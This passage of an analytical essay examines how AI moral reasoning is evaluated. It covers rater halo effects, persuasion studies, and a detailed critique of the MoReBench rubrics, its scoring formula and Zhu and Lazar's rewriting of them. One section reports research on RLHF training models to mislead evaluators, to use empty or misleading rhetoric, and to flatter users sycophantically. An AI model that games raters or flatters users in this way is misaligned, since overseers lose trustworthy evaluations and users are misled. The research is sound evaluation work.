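| Unclear, weighs the considerations | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear, only lists them | 2 | 2 |

Scores for clarity and for weighing correlate at 0.95, although the two qualities are unrelated in these texts. Clarity raises the average weighing score by three points, while weighing the considerations raises it by only one.

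Uneven correlations are more reassuring, because a single general impression would not produce them. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations of AI systems on eight qualities. Its scores for clarity, simplicity and interpretability were closely related, but its scores for how much an explanation helps people act were more independent.

Raters can reduce the halo effect by scoring one quality at a time. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 2,377 student essays, and requesting each score separately roughly halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human raters, but the question remains open.

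### When ratings become a training target

Developers use ratings to train language models to produce what raters like, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters reward a confident tone, the model can earn higher scores by sounding confident.

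In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

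| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it removed visible defects from their arguments. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable.

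These results are now mainly of historical interest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the experiment. During training, the model that answered the questions received only a short part of each text, and in 86–88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted the ratings received none of the text, so it could not reward correct answers.

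Chandna and colleagues repeated the second question-answering experiment with a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher predicted ratings at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or try to reproduce the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products.

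*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar problem. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. But in tests on a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a real product, GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, a user told the model that they felt like a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

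None of these experiments trained a model on ratings of moral justifications, so their relevance to ethics is an inference. Chandna and colleagues could solve the problem partly because their questions had correct answers that could be checked against the full text. Many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. A model trained on ratings of moral advice would therefore learn what raters approve of, whether that is good reasoning or pleasant writing.

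Careful raters could make such training useful. If ethicists consistently rewarded explicit weighing, the model would probably write fewer texts like Text A. It might also learn to respond to the facts of each case, because that is one way to write convincing arguments about many cases. But the ethicists would reward Texts B and C equally. As shallow advisers learned to write more like value-sensitive ones, even the best possible rater would find it harder to tell them apart.

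### Persuasion

Skilled persuasion is also different from good reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. People rated a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a debater or an AI that argued for it. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the position than a control conversation about something else did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

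People who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from quantity. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Confident language did not explain the AI's advantage, since it used fewer emphatic words than its human opponents, though it also hedged less.

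The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

An argument can change what someone believes without giving reasons that support its conclusion. The hospital lawyer, for example, can persuade the nurse with a false claim about what patients usually want. Good reasons can also fail to persuade, as when the daughter finds no fault in Text B's reasons but still wants the information withheld from her father. An ethicist could therefore rate a text's reasoning too highly if she gives it credit for changing her mind without asking what changed it.

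In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked about charity rated the AI above the fundraisers on all 14 questions about methods of persuasion. The researchers suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, which would be another halo effect.

### When style reflects good reasoning

Some of these features are real virtues. Clarity makes a justification more useful because the nurse has to understand it before she can check it. Completeness matters too, because leaving out the daughter's fear would remove a relevant consideration from Text B. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short replies, people rated its arguments as weaker, which may have been partly fair because the AI gave them less information.

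Style can also be a real clue to quality. When Hosking and colleagues checked the texts in their experiment themselves, they found fewer factual errors in those with more complex language. A reader who trusted those texts more because of their style would sometimes have been right, even though style is a poor reason to trust a text.

Removing all effects of style from the ratings would also remove some of the evidence of good reasoning. Suppose ethicists award one point for each consideration that a text weighs properly, and each takes 40 words to explain. A text that weighs three considerations will be 80 words longer than one that weighs a single consideration, and will score two points more. A statistical correction that removed the whole effect of length would make the two texts look equally good. Any correction for length, including the one in MoReBench, risks removing some deserved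 points.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing texts that contain the same reasoning, such as Text A and its polished version. If ethicists rate the polished version two points higher, the difference must come from style. If they rate a plainly written Text B higher than both, they have probably also noticed the weighing.

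## Do scoring guides written by philosophers separate strong from weak reasoning?

A rater with a rubric looks for particular things in a text, such as an explanation of why the father's request outweighs his daughter's wish. Polished prose may therefore sway her less than it would a rater who gives an overall impression. *MoReBench* applied this idea to moral reasoning on a large scale in October 2025. In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that its rubrics make language models look worse at moral reasoning than they are.

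### What the experts wrote

The team recruited 53 experts. About 64% had a doctorate, some in law, and the rest had a lower degree plus professional experience related to moral philosophy. More than half lived in the United States. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind *MoReBench*, acknowledges that most of the experts came from Western countries.

The 1,000 dilemmas each end in a choice between two actions. In 59% of them, the model advises a person, such as a teacher considering leaving the profession. In the rest, the model has to act itself, for example as the training system of a chess academy whose students have come to depend on it. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and a second expert revised them. This produced 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma.

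Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critically important merit, and fewer than one in ten weights are negative. The experts sorted the criteria into five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding harmful advice.

The experts were told to write criteria that a Kantian and a consequentialist could both accept, and reviewers were told to remove any that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject. For a further test with 150 examples, experts instead wrote criteria from within a single moral theory. Models' reasoning traces scored highest on the Kantian criteria, averaging 65.9 out of 100, and lowest on criteria from David Gauthier's theory, averaging 56.7. Gauthier derives morality from the rules that self-interested bargainers would agree on.

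### From criteria to a score

A real rubric is long, but three criteria for the nurse's case are enough to show how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Weight | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the father's request outweighs the daughter's wish, or the reverse | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Recognises the father's claim to make his own decisions | +2 | Met | Met |
| Advises the nurse to lie to the father | −3 | Not met | Not met |

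A text satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by not meeting it. Its score is the weight of the criteria it satisfies divided by the weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs in both. Text A satisfies the second and third criteria, so it scores (2 + 3) / 8, or 62.5%. Texts B and C satisfy all three and score 100%.

The formula that *MoReBench* prints is slightly different:

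s = Σ sgn(p) × r × p / Σ |p|

Here p is the weight of a criterion, sgn(p) is its sign, and r is either 1 or −1. The team describes r as the "fulfillment" of the criterion, which suggests that r is 1 when a text meets it. But sgn(p) × p is always positive, so on this reading a text would gain points for meeting negative criteria. Text B would score (3 + 2 − 3) / 8 = 0.25, and would score the maximum of 1 if it also advised the nurse to lie.

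The formula works only if r = 1 means that the text satisfies the criterion in the wanted direction. Text A then scores (−3 + 2 + 3) / 8 = 0.25 and Text B scores 1. The lowest possible score is −1, although the team describes a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 1 to the score, halving the result and multiplying by 100 gives the percentages above. The published model scores seem to use this percentage scale. For example, GPT-5's traces satisfied 51.5% to 84.6% of the criteria, depending on the dimension, and scored 61.3 overall, which would be about 0.23 on the scale from −1 to 1.

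Text A loses a lot in this small rubric because one criterion about weighing carries three of the eight points. In a full rubric, weighing can count for much less. In one published example, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research when a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. The writer can meet most of them by mentioning something, such as the possible loss of grant funding or the fact that Alex is the strongest climber. Only four, with a combined weight of 11, require the writer to weigh competing values, state a conclusion or connect the conclusion to the reasons.

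A very thorough version of Text A could therefore list every consideration in the Himalayan case without weighing them or reaching a conclusion, and still score 40 out of 51 (78%). That is higher than the 72.3% average for the models' final answers across all the dilemmas. Other rubrics may give more credit for weighing considerations, but under this one a long list would score higher than a short argument like Text B.

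### The length correction

Longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion, so the team also publishes a corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

Correcting for length changes the rankings greatly. Before the correction, the traces of a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored highest, at 70.3, but they averaged 3,691 characters, so their score fell to 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1's traces averaged 1,272 characters, so their score fell less, from 50.9 to 40.0, and the model ranked first.

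The team wants to reward efficient thinking because people often have to decide quickly, but dividing the score by length penalizes long answers heavily. A model that writes twice as much needs twice the raw score to get the same corrected score, which is impossible once the raw score is above 50. A perfect answer of 500 words, or roughly 3,000 characters, would get a corrected score of 33 and rank below Claude's traces.

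An almost empty answer would get an even higher corrected score. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, and a model could satisfy them all with one harmless sentence of 100 characters. It would score about 10 before the correction and nearly 100 after it. None of the models did this, but the example shows that the corrected score is a poor guide to reasoning quality. The uncorrected score is more informative, even though it favours long texts.

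### How well do the markers agree?

Checking 23 criteria for every answer is slow, so the team wanted a language model to do it. To test the idea, the team had three models answer 100 of the dilemmas. Two experts independently marked whether each answer met each criterion, 7,176 decisions in all. The team reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the experts, which it calls excellent agreement.

This kappa measures whether the experts agreed on what a text contained, not on how good it was. It also doesn't show that a different philosopher would have chosen similar criteria for the same dilemma.

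The figure of 0.75 may also be too high. The team reports a second measure of how closely the two experts' marks match, a macro-F1 of 74.9 out of 100. This is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", and each would be 100 if the experts had applied that mark to exactly the same criteria. When two raters use "met" equally often, kappa can be calculated directly from macro-F1:

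κ = 2 × 0.749 − 1 ≈ 0.50

If one expert used "met" more often than the other, kappa could be slightly higher, but it would not reach 0.75. The reported kappa may be the macro-F1, mislabeled. A kappa of 0.50 would still mean better agreement than chance, but few people would call it excellent.

Most of the LLM judges the team tried matched one expert's marks better than the other expert did. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 77.9. The team chose GPT-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, because it reached 77.2 for $1.91, while GPT-5 cost $156.12. If GPT-oss-120b and the expert each mark 70% of the criteria as met, a score of 77.2 means they disagree on about 19% of the criteria, or four or five in an average rubric.

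Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over hundreds of dilemmas, but a consistent bias would not. The team therefore checked whether the judge was less accurate for some models than for others, and found it about equally accurate for all three. Because those models had all followed the same instructions to write around 500 words in the manner of an expert, the check can't show whether the judge would be as accurate on plain prose written by a nurse.

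### Texts written to be weak

The team also tested directly whether the rubrics separate good reasoning from bad. Six experts shared 30 dilemmas and wrote a low-, a medium- and a high-quality text for each, all about 500 words long. The three texts argued for the same conclusion, which the team had assigned at random. GPT-oss-120b then marked the texts, and the scores for the three levels differed significantly.

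So the rubrics can detect some differences in quality, but the instructions to the expert writers made these differences easy to find. For the low-quality text, the writers had to reason like an average middle-school pupil, "ignore" important considerations and overlook many of the people affected. For the high-quality text, they had to reason like a trained philosopher and cover everything relevant. A rubric that mostly counts considerations will give fewer points to a writer who left them out on purpose.

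Language models seldom write like middle-school pupils. The polished version of Text A mentions everyone involved, uses the vocabulary of medical ethics and sounds professional, but it never weighs anything. The medium-quality texts came closest to this because their instructions asked for more sophisticated vocabulary and superficial reasoning, but the instructions also asked the writers to miss key considerations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a fluent and complete text would score on the rubrics if its only fault were that its conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons.

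A second group of five experts wrote high-quality texts supporting the opposite conclusions. These texts scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.53 for the first group's, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.56). The team concludes that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

This comparison can't support that conclusion, because each group argued for a random mixture of verdicts. If half the rubrics strongly favour the verdict assigned to the first group and half favour the opposite verdict, each group gains points on half the dilemmas and loses points on the other half. The group averages are then equal even though every rubric is biased. To detect the bias, the team would have to compare the two texts about each dilemma and check whether their scores differ by more than marking errors would explain.

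These texts also provide the closest thing to a human score on the benchmark, although the team doesn't say which scale it used. If 0.53 and 0.55 are on the scale from −1 to 1, they correspond to about 77%, roughly the same as the best model's final answers (77.6%). If they are simple proportions (53% and 55%), the philosophers scored lower than the final answers of every model tested, the weakest of which reached 63.4%. The comparison is rough because the models' answers were mostly longer and covered many more dilemmas. Still, philosophers who were trying to reason well did not clearly outscore the best model on either scale.

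### What the models missed

The team gave the 500 public dilemmas to 14 models from 2025 and marked both their reasoning traces and final answers. The table shows the average share of criteria they satisfied.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Satisfied by traces | Satisfied by final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
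| Logical process | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

(The text of *MoReBench* gives lower trace averages for logical process and harmless outcome, 41.5% and 77.5%, but the results for the individual models add up to the figures in the table. Scale AI's summary also agrees with the table.)

Scale AI concludes that models have learned to avoid harmful advice without learning to reason soundly. That may be true, but a high score for harmlessness also requires much less of a model than a high score for logic. In the Himalayan rubric, both criteria for a harmless outcome are negative. One penalises a text for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, so even a blank page would satisfy it.

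The label "logical process" is also misleading in places. According to the instructions, this dimension covers how a text weighs different considerations and connects them to its conclusion. But in the Himalayan rubric, all seven criteria with this label require the text to mention a particular risk or consequence, such as damage to the researchers' reputation. The criterion about weighing competing values is labeled "identifying".

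The same problem affects the team's main example of poor logic. In the dilemma about the chess academy, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points because its trace left out that students who stop thinking for themselves will perform worse in tournaments. This link is relevant, and a good adviser might well mention it, but a trace can carefully weigh fairness against the students' development without including it. We can't tell from the average of 47.9% how often the models failed to weigh considerations and how often they failed to mention a particular one.

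In other cases, the criteria did catch the kind of fault that makes Text A shallow. In one, an AI that distributes medical supplies had to choose between giving tests away and charging a small fee to fund better ones. Claude Opus 4.1's trace listed five considerations and included an instruction to "provide a balanced analysis". It lost points because it offered no actionable steps. The team found that Claude models often recommended a compromise in their traces without specifying what it would involve. Here the rubric gives a precise reason for a low mark, which a general score for thoughtfulness doesn't.

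But a trace can be just a plan for the answer. Claude Opus 4.1's traces satisfied only 32.3% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, while its final answers satisfied 67.4%. The gap was even larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose traces scored 36.1 overall and whose answers scored 74.3. The developers of Gemini and some other models keep the full trace private, so the team generally had to mark an automatic summary, and a low score may reflect what the summary left out.

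Larger models also did no better than smaller ones. In the Claude, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the smallest model had the highest uncorrected trace score. Trace scores were almost unrelated to results in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The team suggests that moral reasoning is a separate ability, and that larger models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. If larger models do this, the trace score partly measures how much a model writes down, and a low score may not mean poor reasoning.

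### Do good traces go with good answers?

Across the 14 models, better traces were only weakly linked to better answers, though we might expect a clear link if models' answers depend on their traces. The correlation between the uncorrected scores was 0.21, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.47). With the length correction it was 0.47, still not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The corrected figure may be inflated because the team divided both scores by length, so a model that writes briefly throughout will tend to do well on both, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

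A correlation between averages can't show what happened in any particular dilemma, so the team also replaced a model's own trace with text that experts had written for one of the opposing conclusions. Three models changed their original choice in 81% to 92% of trials when the expert's text argued against it, but in only 1% to 10% when the text argued for it.

This is much better evidence than a correlation would be that the content of a trace can change the verdict. Project Ariadne's agent, by contrast, kept its answer even when forced to start from a false claim about the climate. The difference may come from the questions, since an argument can more easily change a model's answer to a moral dilemma with two defensible answers.

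The team considers the result a sign that traces are probably faithful in moral cases. But the models were following an argument someone else had supplied. A model's own trace could still begin from a fixed preference, as the hospital lawyer's memos do. If someone replaced his draft with a good argument for silence and asked him to finish it, he might recommend silence. This would show that the draft can influence his conclusion, but not that patient autonomy shaped the drafts he writes himself.

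### Giving the models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar doubt that a score of 60% or 75% on these rubrics indicates poor reasoning, because a person answering a moral question doesn't normally mention every relevant consideration, but the experts had to produce at least 20 criteria per dilemma. To make the comparison fairer, Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task of writing rubrics, using 100 of the dilemmas. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as a criterion in the model's rubric.

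| Model | Human rubric content captured by the model's rubric | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human content. Zhu and Lazar infer that these models know the relevant considerations and leave some out of their answers because nobody asked for a complete list. This is a reasonable explanation of part of the gap.

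The results for the small models make the capture rate look less impressive, though. Mistral 7B, a much weaker system, captured slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing moral considerations may be easy even for small models, or the judge may have accepted broad criteria as matches for specific ones. A useful control would compare the human criteria with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If generic points about stakeholders and consequences in that rubric still captured a large share, the figures in the table would mean much less.

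In the same study, Zhu and Lazar also used software that represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers and compares the lists. This method gave a lower figure, with only 53.5% of the human concepts in all 500 dilemmas having a close counterpart in a model's rubric. They warn that the software is sensitive to wording and can miss moral similarities. The true overlap could lie between the two figures.

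In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human experts, they also found 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the human ones. The models' total covers 11 models, each compared separately with the human rubric.

Almost half of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as taking concrete steps or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Without this category, the models' advantage falls from 2.3 times as many points to 1.6 times.

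One dilemma concerns a music journalist considering an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. A model's rubric added that the investigation was ongoing and that the journalist could consult an editor. All four points are sensible, but the advice to consult someone would fit many work dilemmas, whereas the point about the other band members requires some thought about this one.

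### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also suggest that the scores are low because many of the human-written criteria are too demanding or too narrow. They first paired human-written and model-written criteria that make roughly the same point, then had GPT-oss-120b apply both to the same answer. Across 5,181 pairs, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%.

Zhu and Lazar's examples show that wording matters, but not always for the reason they give. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the human criterion is whether an answer "honestly assesses" if a dormitory room is suitable and humane for the dog, while the model's version is whether the answer considers the dog's welfare. The same answer failed the first and passed the second. Zhu and Lazar are right that words like "honestly" make a criterion unclear, since it is hard to say what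 the word adds.

In a dilemma about retracting a scientific paper, however, the human criterion requires an answer to consider the possible legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's version only requires it to acknowledge the legal risks. An answer that mentions a risk without explaining how it bears on the decision has the same defect as Text A, and it would fail the human criterion. Zhu and Lazar, though, treat the extra condition as an obstacle created by the wording.

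They then applied one of the benchmark's own rules to all 11,450 human-written criteria for the public dilemmas. Under this rule, a criterion should describe something most good answers would contain, not just one possible line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria it judged to break the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved or replaced the rewrites. The two models changed 44% of the criteria.

To meet one original criterion, for example, an answer had to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward". Under the new version, it has to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and future care. Many good answers would not mention the therapist's uncertainty, so the change seems fair, but it also makes the criterion much easier to meet.

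The mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Original criteria | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Almost all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. For the five models that Zhu and Lazar examined in more detail, scores on these criteria rose from between 52 and 59 to between 94 and 97. Scores on the unchanged criteria were between 84 and 89 both times.

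### Good reasoning or an easy test?

Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. The five models scored more than 84 on the criteria that philosophers wrote and no model altered, which supports this conclusion. If the other criteria were too narrow, the original totals understated how many of the important considerations the models had covered.

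This argument depends on GPT-5.4 having picked the right criteria to rewrite. It had to judge what most good answers would contain, and a language model may base this on what language models usually write. Points that models tend to leave out would then look optional, even if a thoughtful ethicist would insist on them. The five models had scored below 60 on the criteria GPT-5.4 picked. We would expect this if the criteria were too narrow, but also if GPT-5.4 tended to overlook the same points as the other models.

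Zhu and Lazar tried to rule out a quirk of one judge by having three models apply the rule to criteria from 15 sources. All three gave the human criteria the lowest marks. On average, 60% of the human criteria passed, compared with 81% of those written by models. But all three judges agreed on rejecting only 24% of the human criteria, far fewer than the 44% that Zhu and Lazar had rewritten. Using three models also doesn't remove any preference that language models share. The study had no panel of philosophers to judge whether the rejected criteria were dispensable.

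The experts were also told to make each criterion "highly specific" to its dilemma, an instruction that Zhu and Lazar's check leaves out. A criterion can be specific and still describe something that most good answers contain, but writing 20 such criteria isn't easy. Some experts may have broken one rule because they were trying to follow the other.

The scores show no clear sign that the two models rewrote the criteria to suit themselves. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3, both close to the average gain of 18.4. But the new wording may have helped all the models equally, since it resembles the way they write.

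The results may instead mean that the rewritten rubrics no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Models satisfy about 95% of the changed criteria, which leaves little room for their scores on those criteria to differ. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model, finished 1.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models in early 2026. The rubrics probably test something that both models can do, rather than showing that the two reason about ethics almost equally well.

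The original rubrics had much the same weakness, though the rewriting made it worse. Before the rewriting, Gemma was only 3.3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and already well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 3.5 9B, another small model, outscored GPT-5.4.

Both readings could be partly right. Even small models may now know which considerations matter in a written dilemma, in which case they will all score near the top on a test of coverage. A high coverage score would then be weak evidence that a model weighs considerations well. Zhu and Lazar think their results also show that models can do this, but the total score is poor evidence for that claim because it combines a few criteria about weighing with many more about what an answer mentions.

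Zhu and Lazar rescored only the models' answers. Rescoring the texts that experts wrote for the original benchmark could help settle the matter. If the texts in the style of a middle-school pupil also scored close to 90 on the rewritten criteria, the rubrics would no longer be able to detect bad reasoning. If those texts scored far lower, the models' high scores would mean more, but that result still wouldn't show that the rubrics can detect a fluent text that weighs no considerations.

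Zhu and Lazar concede that rubrics don't test whether an argument is logically valid or whether its recommendation fits the rest of the answer. They also concede that a model that does well on carefully prepared dilemmas may fail in messier situations where it has to identify what matters on its own, and that a score of 60% can't be called good or bad without knowing how people would do on the same task. The experts' 60 high-quality texts are a start toward a human standard, but too few people wrote them and the scale of their scores is too uncertain for them to serve as one.

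Finally, they say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. More careful criteria could not settle it either, because Text C meets every criterion that Text B does.

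## Do well-rated justifications go with sensitivity to moral facts?

No rubric can separate Text C from Text B, but ratings could still be useful if advisers who write good justifications also tend to change their verdicts for good reasons. Researchers could check this without looking inside the adviser. They would score each adviser's justification in the nurse's case, then use matched cases to see whether the verdict changes when the father would rather not know and stays the same when he moves to a bed by the window.

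A simple measure for each adviser would be:

sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when a decisive fact changes − share that change when an irrelevant fact changes

A perfectly value-sensitive adviser scores 1. The hospital lawyer never changes his verdict, so he scores 0. An adviser who tosses a coin also scores 0, because her verdict changes half the time whichever fact changes. If the highest-rated justifications came mainly from advisers with high sensitivity, a high rating would be evidence about the adviser as well as the text.

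Six recent studies each measured part of this, but none scored the quality of justifications and also tested the same cases with both kinds of change. They therefore can't show how closely rated quality goes with sensitivity to moral facts. They do show how reasons and verdicts vary separately, and one comes fairly close to the full test.

### Kohlberg's stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* classified models' justifications using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg, an American psychologist, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. He was more interested in their reasons than their answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages. The table illustrates each stage with a reason for telling the father the truth, and gives the study's percentages.

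| Stage | A reason for telling the father | Models' responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | The nurse will be in trouble if someone catches her lying | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | He will be easier to look after if he trusts her | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Social expectations | A good nurse doesn't deceive her patients | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Rules and law | Hospital policy requires an honest answer | 10% | 50% |
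| 5. Social contract and rights | Patients accept care on the understanding that they decide about their own lives | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | Deceiving him would violate his dignity, whatever the policy | 31% | 5% |

The team gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, a runaway trolley and a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth. It used three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage.

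Stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, accounted for 86% of the responses. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The team concludes that the models are probably practising "moral ventriloquism", meaning they have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing the reasoning itself.

A high stage is weak evidence of good reasoning. For example, a judge might well put Text A at Stage 5 because it appeals to autonomy and trust, although it never weighs one value against another. But the finding that models sound alike on every dilemma doesn't show that they ignore the facts.

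One reason may be that the scale has a ceiling, as the rewritten MoReBench criteria did. The judge put nearly every response in the top two of six stages, which left little room for dilemmas or models to differ. The share in those two stages may be even higher than 86%. One of the team's charts shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, and almost none at lower stages, which would put about 98% of all responses at Stages 5 and 6.

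The team also reports an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model as evidence of "near-robotic" consistency. According to the appendix, the calculation treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, and the version of the statistic named there ignores any shift that all the models share. If every model reasoned exactly one stage lower about the doctor than about the trolley, the correlation could still be 1. The narrow range of averages is better evidence of uniformity.

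Language models also did all the scoring. The team compared three judges, whose average scores were 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. The judges could still have disagreed about individual responses, since one judge's Stage 6 texts could be another's Stage 5 texts. The team acknowledges that judges with the same kind of training might reward the same rhetoric, and recommends checking the scores against human ones.

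It also concedes that its argument may be circular, because developers train models to talk about rights and universal principles, which Kohlberg's top stages describe. In reply, it points to a programming model that supposedly scored lower because it had received less moral training. But that model averaged 5.33, higher than six others, including GPT-4o.

### Reasons and actions

The team's main evidence of incoherence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for actions the team considers low-stage. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps between the two. Overall, though, reasons and actions were clearly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other).

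Even the gaps are hard to interpret. In its charts, the team classifies actions as rule-breaking or rule-following, and treats rule-breaking as the natural result of post-conventional reasoning. Kohlberg's theory doesn't require this, because people can have principled reasons for keeping a rule. In the doctor's dilemma, nearly all the responses followed the rule, which was presumably to tell the truth. Text B does the same, so this scheme could count it as a mismatch even though its verdict follows from its reasons.

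The actions also varied much more than the stages did. Nearly all the responses broke a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, while responses to the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas were mixed. So the models' verdicts depended on the dilemma, even if their reasons sounded alike. We can't tell which facts made the difference, because the six dilemmas differ in many ways. Matched cases would be more informative, such as one in which Heinz can't afford the drug and one in which the pharmacist offers it free.

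### The same conflict told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made controlled changes of this kind, though mostly to features that shouldn't matter. They collected 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

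Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. They could also ask for more information. Of about 129,000 judgements, 12.4% differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

Small irrelevant edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of these changes to chance, because a model's three verdicts on the original post were not all the same in 8.3% of cases. But three runs give more chances for disagreement than one. A single extra run would probably have differed from the usual verdict only 3% to 6% of the time, so the edits seem to have had a small effect of their own.

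Retelling the story had a much larger effect. When a post no longer mentioned the forum, or when it described the narrator as "the main person", 24.3% of verdicts changed. However, for these versions the models were also asked who was "in the wrong" or "at fault", instead of whether the narrator was "the asshole". Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable.

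Verdicts changed in 10.8% of cases when the new version contained a sentence meant to persuade. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine often makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models returned the verdict that nobody was at fault. After the rewriting model replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three returned the verdict that he was.

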